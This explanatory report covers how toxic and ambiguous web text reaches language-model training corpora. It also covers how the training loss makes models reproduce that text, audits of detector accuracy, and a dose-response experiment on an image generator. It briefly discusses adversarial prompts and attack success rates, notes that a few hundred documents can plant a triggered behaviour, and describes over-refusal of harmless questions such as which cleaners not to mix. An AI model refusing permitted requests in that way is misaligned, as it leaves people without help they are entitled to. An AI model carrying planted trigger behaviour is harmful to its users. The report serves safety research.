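# Harmful and ambiguous web text in AI training data, and how it leads to unsafe outputs

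## How a model learns from web text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what would plausibly come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, most of it from public web pages. Those pages include encyclopedia entries and recipes, but also threats, instructions for making weapons, and a lot of casual advice that would injure anyone who followed it. A model trained on all of this can produce any of it, whether the user asked an innocent question or worked hard to extract it.

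Developers have tried deleting harmful pages from the training data, rewriting them, and further training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Judging these remedies requires some understanding of how a model learns from a page.

### From web page to training corpus

In an imaginary thread on a home-repair forum, someone has tried to clear a blocked drain with a cleaner that didn't work, and a reply recommends pouring in a different brand on top of the first. Nobody mentions that some drain cleaners react violently with one another.

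The thread's route into a model usually begins with Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2007. Its archive for November 2026 contains 2.2 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier crawl, which copied pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks and included 0.7 billion addresses that were new to the archive. Common Crawl publishes each crawl both as raw page code and as a much smaller set of plain-text files.

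Most of that plain text is poor training material, such as menus, error messages, gibberish and repeated paragraphs. In 2019 Google researchers released C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a cleaned version of a single month's crawl. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists all the cleaning rules, which are crude. They keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark. They drop any page with fewer than five sentences, any page with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), and any page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. A language detector then discards any page it rates as less than 99% likely to be English. About 750 gigabytes of text remained. These rules would have removed the drain thread if a single reply contained a listed swear word, but not because of the advice about the second cleaner.

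Later corpora are larger and more carefully cleaned, though the cleaning has much the same aims. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) processed 96 crawls. They extracted the text from the raw page code because the ready-made text files kept too many menus. They used a blocklist to remove adult sites and a classifier to remove pages that did not look English. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), roughly 40% of documents pass this language test. After further filters for repetition and low quality, about 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) remained. Removing near-duplicates within each crawl reduced this to 20 trillion, and a last set of formatting rules reduced it to 15 trillion. One of those rules drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

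Penedo and colleagues chose these steps by training small models on differently processed versions of the data and comparing their scores on tests of knowledge and common sense. Only the adult-site blocklist and the masking of email and IP addresses relate to whether a page could hurt someone, and harmful text still gets through.

Developers then blend the web text with other sources. Most companies keep their methods secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the institute's Olmo 3 models. The institute started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Web pages make up 76.1% of the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, and academic papers and computer code make up most of the rest.

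Some pages in such a mix count more than others. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times each. The scores come from a classifier whose examples of good text were chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. A clear, confident forum reply could plausibly score well whether or not its advice is sound.

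### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and longest training stage, and in Olmo 3's case the building of the base model takes over 90% of the computing power. The procedure is simple to state. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that does come next, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and moves on. The quantity it tries to make small is the next-token loss:

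L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

In this formula, x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the tokens before it, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. The sum runs over every position in the text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the position adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If it gave the token a probability of 0.01, the position adds 4.6. A model therefore lowers its loss by giving higher probability to whatever text the corpus contains.

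Suppose a prompt occurs many times in the training data. Let q(y) be the share of those occurrences that continue with y, and let p(y) be the probability the model assigns to y. The average loss on the prompt is −Σ q(y) log p(y), which is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of q, which depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, a measure of mismatch that is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the same identity for a whole corpus.

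The formula has no term for whether a continuation is true, kind or safe. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares the standard objective with several alternatives that include a score R for how acceptable each sentence is, which can come from an automatic toxicity classifier. One alternative multiplies a sentence's contribution by exp(R/β), where β is a constant, so that an insult counts for less than a polite remark. The standard loss gives every sentence the same weight, so a sentence counts for more only if it is repeated.

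### A worked example

If a prompt appears 100 times in the training data, followed by a harmless continuation 96 times and an unsafe one 4 times, a model that imitated this data perfectly would give that prompt an unsafe answer 4% of the time.

A model cannot lower its training loss by giving unsafe continuations less probability than their share of the data. If that share is 4% and the model also gives them 4%, the average loss on the harmless-or-unsafe choice is 0.168. If the model gave them only 1%, the loss would rise to 0.194, and it would grow without limit as the probability approached zero. Training on this objective therefore pushes a probability below 4% back up to 4%.

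If each answer independently has a 4% chance of being unsafe, the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in 50 is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%.

If the prompt is reworded to resemble posts on a hostile forum where 60 of every 100 continuations are unsafe, the same model, with no further training, will give unsafe answers 60% of the time. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in five is then 99%. This can happen even when the user has asked for nothing objectionable, because the prompt's spelling, tone and vocabulary help determine which part of the data the model imitates.

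Real models depart from this ideal. Few prompts occur 100 times word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar passages. Software that draws text from a model also often cuts off the least likely tokens. Still, the ideal is plausible. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes good calibration as a natural result of this loss and a common finding in models fresh from pretraining. The style of a prompt also matters in practice. Korbak and colleagues note that a prompt containing low-quality code tends to draw out more low-quality code, even when the user wants good code.

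*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment close to the toy example. It split about 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had several models continue each first half 25 times. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, which roughly means language rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from that year, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.87 when the prompt was toxic and 0.50 when it was not. If all the non-toxic prompts carried equal risk, a chance of 0.50 would mean that a little under 3% of continuations were toxic.

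Gehman and colleagues also gave GPT-2, a smaller and older model, further pretraining on either toxic or non-toxic web documents, then let it write without a prompt. Before this training, the chance that at least one of 25 passages would be toxic was 0.33. It was 0.93 after training on the toxic documents and 0.09 after training on the non-toxic ones. The exact values are uncertain because the toxicity classifier agreed with human judges on only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, but that error rate does not explain such a large difference.

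### Midtraining and post-training

After training on the full mix, most developers now add midtraining, a shorter, later part of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected dataset. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the practice is fairly consistent. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, with a heavy share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and high-quality web pages made up 22.5%. The mix included 5.9 billion tokens of Reddit discussions that another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Midtraining uses the same loss as earlier pretraining, but the model learns to imitate a different selection of text.

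The result is a base model, which has been through pretraining, including any midtraining, but not post-training. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

Post-training turns this into something that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Ettinger and colleagues use three methods in succession.

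- Supervised fine-tuning applies the familiar next-token loss to example conversations, so that the model imitates a helpful assistant. (Fine-tuning in general means further training of an existing model on a small dataset, and people outside the original developer can do it too.)
- Preference tuning works on pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.
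- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and strengthens whatever led to high scores, such as a solution that a checking program confirms.

Unlike the pretraining loss, the training signal in preference tuning and reinforcement learning includes a judgement of which outputs are better or worse. These stages come after pretraining and use much less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. In the worked example, safety training is meant to push the 4% towards zero for the kinds of request it covers, but it does not erase what the model learned from the four unsafe continuations.

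### Harmful, ambiguous and incomplete text

So far, this report has used "unsafe" for several different problems with a page. The clearest is harmful data, which is text that promotes or enables harm. A page of such text is a toxic page, such as a post that gives a stranger's home address and urges readers to go and frighten her. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a newspaper report about the same harassment campaign. Word lists easily misclassify these pages because both kinds use the same vocabulary.

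Ambiguous data is text that is useful or dangerous depending on context outside the text. A table showing how much of a common painkiller damages the liver helps a nurse, but it could also help someone who wants to hurt themselves. The table is the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't show which use a reader intends.

The drain thread has a different defect, which is missing safety context. Its advice is dangerous for everybody, but the page includes no warning. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a real web page that also lacks context. The page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs, and then invites readers to post a comment. Nothing on the page is false, but it doesn't condemn the killings. A model that trains on it practices predicting the flat description but not an explanation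 of what was wrong, because the page doesn't contain one.

### Requests, attacks and refusals

A well-intentioned prompt comes from someone who seeks no harmful output, such as a person asking how to clear a blocked drain. An adversarial prompt is written to draw out content the model was trained to withhold, for example by presenting a request for a weapon recipe as a scene in a play. The two differ in the user's purpose, which the model cannot observe directly. Both can lead the model to produce the same unsafe text.

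The usual measure of resistance to adversarial prompts is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, so a lower rate is safer. A model that complies with 30 of 200 requests has a rate of 15%. The rate depends on who wrote the requests, how the testers judge an answer, and how many attempts they allow. For the imitator in the worked example, testers would record about 4% if they took one answer per request, and about 87% if they took 50 and counted the request as fulfilled when any of them was unsafe.

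A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might decline to say which cleaning products should never be mixed because the question mentions poisonous gas. Safety training can lower the attack success rate but also cause more of these refusals, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge a modest increase in their own safety-trained model.

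## What web corpora contain and what cleaning leaves behind

In the worked example, 4 of every 100 continuations were unsafe, and the proportion in real web text may be close to that. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a language model to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two cleaned corpora, C4 and FineWeb. It classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. FineWeb's makers had discarded most of the text they started with, yet its toxic share was barely lower than Common Crawl's. This is partly because of what the filters look for, and labelling mistakes may also have contributed.

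### The audits of 2021

Earlier researchers could count suspicious pages but had no good way to tell how a page treated its subject. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from a late 2020 crawl. A list of hateful phrases flagged 6.4% of pages, a simple statistical classifier 4.0%, and a neural network trained on social media posts 5.2%. The totals are similar, but each detector found clear hate speech that the others missed. Many of the pages the neural network flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

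Luccioni and Viviano also tested a popular cleaning method, which ranks pages by how well a language model trained on a high-quality source such as Wikipedia predicts their text. It worked fairly well on pornography. In the best-ranked third, 0.4% of pages contained three or more terms from a list of sexual words, compared with 3.1% in the worst-ranked third. The method did not filter out hateful text, which can be fluent. The neural network flagged hate in 5.8% of pages in the best third and 5.7% in the worst.

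The list of obscenities used to filter C4 was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus built with and without the list. Filtering removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, plausibly because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics, and the list removed some communities' writing at much higher rates than others'. The paper advised against using blocklists to filter web text at all.

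### Three million labelled pages

Mendu and colleagues designed labels to separate web pages that promote harm from those that discuss it. They rate each page as safe, topical or toxic in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under illegal activities, an IBM explainer on ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. Under self-inflicted harm, a suicide-prevention charity's reference list is topical, while a page on how to vomit without anyone hearing is toxic.

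GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the scheme by following a long prompt. The table shows the results as percentages of pages. One page can fall into several categories, so a column can add up to more than its total.

| Kind of harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
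| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

The toxic totals are contamination rates, the share of training examples that a specified classifier labels unsafe. FineWeb's total is lower than Common Crawl's only because a smaller share of its pages are sexual. Every other kind of toxic page is more common in FineWeb, and toxic pages about self-inflicted harm are nearly twice as common. Most of these self-harm pages concern extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts.

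*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical filter that works on web addresses. It checks each address against a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, then scores the words in the address. This catches pornography sites but is unlikely to catch a post praising starvation on an ordinary blogging platform. Blocklists also include some innocent sites, so the corpus described in *GlotCC* (2024) only labels the listed sites and leaves their removal to the user.

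### Why cleaning raised the topical share

Cleaning doubled the share of topical pages in C4 and tripled it in FineWeb because it removed other pages at a higher rate. Common Crawl contains many shopping pages, which quality filters discard. News, health and legal pages mostly consist of full sentences and tend to stay, so they make up more of what is left. Mendu and colleagues found this shift when they sorted the pages by type.

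Suppose a crawl has 10,000 pages, of which 344 are topical. If the filters keep all 344 and cut the total to 3,236, the topical share rises from 3.4% to 10.6%. More generally,

share after cleaning = share before × (k_t / k)

where k_t is the fraction of topical pages that the filters keep and k is the fraction of all pages that they keep. For FineWeb the ratio comes to about 3.1, so a topical page was about three times as likely as an average page to get through. The same calculation for toxic pages gives 0.95. FineWeb's filters let toxic pages through at almost the same rate as everything else. For C4 the toxic ratio is 0.5, which suggests that its crude word list did have some effect.

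These ratios are approximate because the sampled Common Crawl pages may differ from the crawls that the two corpora came from. Still, they fit what else is known about quality filters, which score a page mainly on its surface features. Some site owners serve deliberately defective pages to AI crawlers, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that quality filters also fail to separate these from clean pages of the same kind.

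### How well the detectors work

A toxicity detector's precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and its recall is the share of toxic pages that it flags. To measure both, Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages. The experts agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team also used a public OpenAI collection of 1,680 short texts.

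| Detector | Precision, web pages | Recall, web pages | Precision, short texts | Recall, short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3, given examples | not reported | not reported | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o with the audit's prompt | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| HarmFormer | 0.88 (against GPT-4o's labels) | 0.81 (against GPT-4o's labels) | 0.64 | 0.84 |

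This comparison leaves out keyword lists, but Maini and colleagues tested a profanity checker on web pages that a smaller OpenAI model had scored for safety from 0 (safe) to 5. The checker flagged 3.1% of the pages scoring at least 1 and 9.3% of those scoring at least 3. Most of the unsafe pages evidently contained little swearing.

Perspective API, the Google service that Gehman and colleagues used to score toxicity, mainly targets hate, sexual remarks and bias in short comments. It can miss harmful text that is polite, such as dieting advice that could kill someone. Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and kept the highest score, but the service still missed about half of the toxic pages.

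GPT-4o did much better with its long prompt, which the team had tuned on that model. The prompt did not transfer well to Google's Gemini 2 Flash, which had a recall of 0.55, or to the smaller Gemma 2, which had a recall of only 0.23.

Running GPT-4o over billions of pages would be expensive, so Mendu and colleagues trained a small model, HarmFormer, to imitate it. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters, processes at most 1,024 tokens of a page, and was trained on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. Its scores on web pages measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. GPT-4o identified 79% of the pages that the experts called toxic. If HarmFormer identifies 81% of those, it identifies 64% of the pages the experts would call toxic, plus an unknown part of the 21% that GPT-4o missed. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 85%.

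Language models can also rate harmless text as dangerous. When Maini and colleagues tested small models as safety raters, one scored an article about motorised sunglasses that lower a shade in bright light 4 out of 5. Its stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

### Pages that report hate

HarmFormer has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88 on sexual content, but only 0.59 and 0.44 on hate and violence. GPT-4o is also weaker on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61 against the experts' labels. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to what they call reporting pages, which relay someone's hateful statements without endorsing them.

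A local newspaper might report that a councillor called refugees vermin, quoting the speech at length and mentioning near the end that the police are investigating. The councillor might post the same speech on a personal blog. The two pages would share most of their words but differ in who is speaking and whether the writer endorses the speech. Only a few words, such as "the councillor claimed", may show the difference.

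HarmFormer was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it also learned GPT-4o's errors on these pages, and most of its false alarms were pages that reported on hatred. A developer who filtered with it would delete some news coverage of hatred. At its recall of 0.44, the filter would also leave more than half of the hateful pages in the corpus.

### What a filter would leave behind

If 3.9% of FineWeb documents are toxic, a sample of 100,000 contains 3,900 toxic pages. A filter with a recall of 81% would remove 3,159 of them and miss 741, or about 0.74% of the original documents. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so if toxic pages are of average length, the missed pages in the full corpus would contain about 111 billion tokens, more than all of Olmo 3's midtraining data. At a recall of 64%, the filter would miss toxic pages equal to 1.4% of the original documents.

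How many harmless pages the filter deletes depends on its precision, but the published figures can mislead because the experts' 491 pages were far from typical of the web. Mendu and colleagues ran a deliberately broad prompt over a million pages, which left about 50,000 candidates, and then drew from these so that every topic had some examples. The selected pages carry 167 toxic labels, so up to 34% of them are toxic, compared with about 4% of pages on the raw web.

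The effect of this follows from the definition of precision:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of pages that are toxic, r is recall, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-toxic pages that the detector flags. On the experts' pages, GPT-4o correctly flagged roughly 132 toxic pages and wrongly flagged roughly 20 of some 324 non-toxic pages, so f was about 6%. If π falls to 3.9% and r and f stay the same, precision drops from 0.87 to about 0.34, which means about two of every three deleted pages would be non-toxic.

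But the false-alarm rate f can't have stayed the same, because at those rates GPT-4o would have flagged about 9% of FineWeb, and it flagged only 3.9%. The rate probably fell because the non-toxic pages in the test were unusually hard to classify. Many were topical pages, which look much more like toxic pages than a recipe does. So the test's false-alarm rate doesn't carry over to the raw web either, and Mendu and colleagues give no precision for randomly drawn pages.

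This makes the audit's own percentages uncertain. If o is the share of pages that GPT-4o flagged, the true share is

π = (o − f) / (r − f)

In the FineWeb sample, 3.9% of pages were labeled toxic, and the labeling caught an estimated 79% of toxic pages. The true share of toxic pages is then 4.9% if no non-toxic pages were wrongly labeled toxic, 3.7% if 1% of them were, and 1.2% if 3% were. With a million pages sampled per corpus, nearly all the uncertainty comes from labeling errors rather than chance variation in the sample. The true share for FineWeb is probably between 1% and 5%.

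The comparison between corpora is also uncertain because GPT-4o may mistake topical pages for toxic ones. If it does so for one topical page in ten, about the rate its errors on the experts' pages would allow, the mistakes add about 1 percentage point to FineWeb's toxic share and 0.3 to Common Crawl's. FineWeb may then be somewhat cleaner than the table implies. The figure for its largest toxic category, self-inflicted harm, is especially doubtful. The experts' set has only 12 toxic labels in that category, and GPT-4o's precision there was 0.59, which fits 10 correct flags and 7 false ones.

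### Searching a whole corpus

A sample of a million pages will usually miss very rare material. If one page in ten million explains how to make a particular poison, the sample has about a 90% chance of containing no such page. At that rate, a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, like Olmo 3's after deduplication, would contain about 970 such pages.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, made entire datasets searchable. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb2, which a Swiss project had filtered to train its own language model. Searching for an exact phrase takes a fraction of a second on average, though a search that tolerates spelling mistakes can take several seconds. Each result shows the passage and its web address, so a person can see how the page uses the phrase.

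The results show that a matching phrase is weak evidence that a page is harmful. A search for the German insult "halt die Fresse" (roughly "shut your face") returned a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the slogan. The team also searched English educational pages for "vaccines cause autism". The top results included one page claiming that Japanese data had proved the link and another that asked the question and answered "No". The index is useful for finding and removing a known document, or for checking whether a model copied a passage, but its hit counts are a poor measure of what share of a corpus is toxic.

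Maini and colleagues propose that everyone who releases a corpus should also publish a data safety report card. The first part of the card shows how a sample of the documents is distributed over the scores from 0 to 5. The second part lists how many times per million tokens the corpus contains phrases from 14 lists, one for each kind of harm. Anyone with a searchable copy of the corpus could check these counts.

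The card needs work before it can serve as a standard. Its list for self-harm includes "suicide hotline" and its list for hate includes "hate speech", so a charity's advice page raises the count. Maini and colleagues accept that the counts should not fall to zero, since a page explaining a danger has to name it. The scores also put bad manners and real danger on the same scale, with mild swearing scored 1 and detailed medical advice that could injure someone scored 4. The card would be easier to interpret if it separated pages that discuss a harmful topic from toxic pages and reported the rater's precision on randomly drawn pages.

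### Other languages

Mendu and colleagues examined only English. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, examined 11 open Chinese corpora and found far larger differences between them. They sampled each corpus and used the sample to build a vocabulary in which any phrase repeated often enough became a single token. A language model then classified the tokens as normal or "polluted", a category that included pornography, gambling, gaming and video spam, and meaningless fragments.

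The polluted share ranged from 0.5% in the cleanest corpus to 83% in OSCAR, a broad multilingual collection. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, it was 35% in 2021 and 80% in 2026, though it rose and fell in between. These figures can't be compared with the 4.1% for English pages. Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, which probably gives extra weight to heavily repeated spam. They also counted advertisements for online games as pollution, which are not toxic by Mendu and colleagues' definition. A fixed word list is a poor defence because 96% of the 106,671 polluted tokens in Zhang and colleagues' study appeared in only one corpus. One of the few that appeared in nearly all of them was "old driver", slang for someone who knows where to find pornography.

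### Corpora that nobody outside can inspect

These audits all concern public corpora. The leading AI companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders have only indirect clues about what they contain. One clue comes from GPT-4o's vocabulary, which OpenAI released. Zhang and colleagues recount that researchers noticed many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling. Such phrases must have been frequent in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but OpenAI may have cleaned the training data afterwards.

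Which websites turn AI crawlers away is another clue to what web corpora contain. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay out, but compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. The share of reputable sites that asked at least one AI crawler to stay out completely rose from 23% in September 2023 to 60.0% in May 2025, when the share of misinformation sites was 9.1%. For Common Crawl's crawler, the May 2025 figures were 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites.

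If that crawler obeys robots.txt files, it can reach about 37 misinformation sites for every 100 reputable ones on the list, compared with about 20 if the files didn't exist. The effect on training data could be smaller, because older crawls still hold pages from before the restrictions. Some sites also block crawlers outright, whatever their robots.txt says. When the researchers posed as one of Anthropic's crawlers, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked them. The figures also count sites rather than pages, and a large newspaper has many more pages than a small conspiracy blog.

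Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues stress that they could not see which sites any company's training data includes. Companies may license news articles, give reliable sources extra weight, use better filters than any described here, or collect material that Common Crawl never reaches. Without access to the corpora, or at least a quality report on each, outsiders cannot tell whether the data behind the most widely used models is cleaner or dirtier than FineWeb.

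## How much harmful data it takes to change a model

If between 1% and 5% of a web corpus is toxic, the effect on a model, and the benefit of removing half of that text, depend on the kind of behaviour in question. Experiments show that a model's general tendency to produce unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe material in its training data. They also show that someone who wants to plant one specific behaviour, triggered by one specific phrase, may need only a few hundred documents, however large the corpus is.

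### One image model at several doses

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) is the most tightly controlled experiment on how the share of unsafe training data affects a model. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator from scratch on seven versions of one collection of captioned images. The original held 7.9 million images, all made by other AI systems. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe for falling into one of nine categories, such as violence, nudity, hate or self-harm. To make the other versions, the researchers deleted the unsafe images, added copies of them, or shrank the collection.

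Each finished model then generated one image for each of 10,000 test prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were meant to elicit unsafe content. The researchers call the 9,000 prompts adversarial, although the models had no safety training to get around. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of images that LlavaGuard labelled unsafe.

| Images in collection | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with copies | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
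|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.9 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 1.0 | 28.2 | 25.5 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.6 | 23.8 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 1.5 | 29.0 | 26.2 |

In the four large collections, unsafe output rose with every increase in contamination, but most of the rise came early. Going from 0% to 1.2% added 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the pattern with a curve:

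q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here p is the percentage of training images that are unsafe, and q is the percentage of outputs that are unsafe. On the fitted curve, q levels off near 27% and completes half of its total rise by p = 1.2%. The curve has four fitted constants and the experiment tested only four values of p, so the close fit is little evidence that 27% is a true ceiling.

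The rise is well supported. Three other classifiers gave very different absolute rates, but all three found that unsafe output increased as the share of unsafe images in the training data went from 0% to 1.2% to 5%. Five training runs with different random seeds on each of the two cleanest datasets gave average unsafe output rates of 17.7% and 21.8%. The five models trained without unsafe images ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, so a single pair of runs could easily have given a misleading estimate of the gap. Tripling the size of the model made little difference.

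The effect varied by type of harm. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images and nudity 27.9%, but including the unsafe images at the original 1.2% dose raised the share of weapon images in the output by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for nudity. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. One plausible reason is that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends more on context.

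### Share or number

A larger collection with the same share of unsafe images also contains more of them, so the researchers made two comparisons to separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number. The first kept the share at 1.2% and varied the size of the collection. The model trained on 7.9 million images produced unsafe output 20.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the model trained on one million. That difference could be due to chance, even though the larger collection had about eight times as many unsafe images. The model trained on 100,000 images had a higher rate, 23.5%, although its collection had the fewest unsafe images. The researchers suspect that so small a collection lacks variety.

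In the second comparison, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 7.9 million images and a collection of one million. Unsafe output was 20.6% with the larger collection and 26.2% with the smaller one. Unsafe images made up 9.6% of the smaller collection without any extra copies. The large collection that needed copies to reach that share produced almost the same result, 26.4%, so the copying probably had little effect on the total.

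Repeated images complicate this comparison. Every model trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats, whatever the size of its collection, so the models with smaller collections trained on each image more often. A given unsafe image was used about 3 times in training with the collection of 7.9 million and about 26 times with the collection of one million. Raising the share of unsafe images from 1.2% to 9.6% therefore also raised the total number used in training, counting repeats, from about 310,000 to about 2.5 million.

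To test whether the number of times a model sees unsafe images matters, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with a 0.6% share of them for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas the standard model with a 1.2% share scored 20.0% on the same prompts. Both models had seen unsafe images about equally often by the end of training, so the 1.2-point gap suggests that share matters more than the number of views. But the gap is small given a sampling error of about 0.6 points on each figure, and the longer run used a single seed, so the researchers limit their claim to a fixed amount of training. Within that limit, removing a given fraction of the unsafe images worked as well at 8 million images as at one million, with no measurable loss of image quality.

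### Rates in ordinary use

Harmless prompts produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, regardless of how much harmful data was in the training set. The test used only 1,000 harmless prompts, and each model generated between 5 and 15 unsafe images, so the test could have missed a small effect but would have detected a change of several percentage points.

The headline rates come from a test in which 90% of the prompts were aimed at unsafe content, so they do not describe normal use. If only one prompt in a hundred were aimed at such content, and the other 99 each had a 1% chance of producing an unsafe image, the overall rate would be 1.17% for the cleanest model and 1.28% for the most contaminated one. The difference would be larger on a service whose users often seek unsafe images. Many of the test prompts came from sites where people share image prompts, so people do make requests like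 these.

Harmful training data may affect a text model's output even when the prompt is harmless. In the GPT-2 experiment by Gehman and colleagues, extra training on toxic documents made the model produce toxic text much more often, even with no prompt.

### What filtering could not remove

The model trained on the cleanest data still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the prompts. LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training images, so the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers rated safe, which removed another 14.7% of the collection. The rate fell only to 13.6%. They also considered whether AI-generated training images were the cause, but a model trained on 1.5 million real web images, excluding those LlavaGuard flagged, had a higher rate of 23.1%.

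Part of the remainder comes from the text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers for the image model. It has already been trained on other data, which the filtering doesn't affect. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe content, lowered the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the image model's ability to combine safe elements. A model that can draw a man, a knife and a red stain may be able to draw a stabbing. They infer this largely by ruling out other causes, so it is less certain than the measured rates.

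The remaining risk also varies between attempts at the same prompt. When the cleanest model generated 16 images each for 256 of the prompts, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did.

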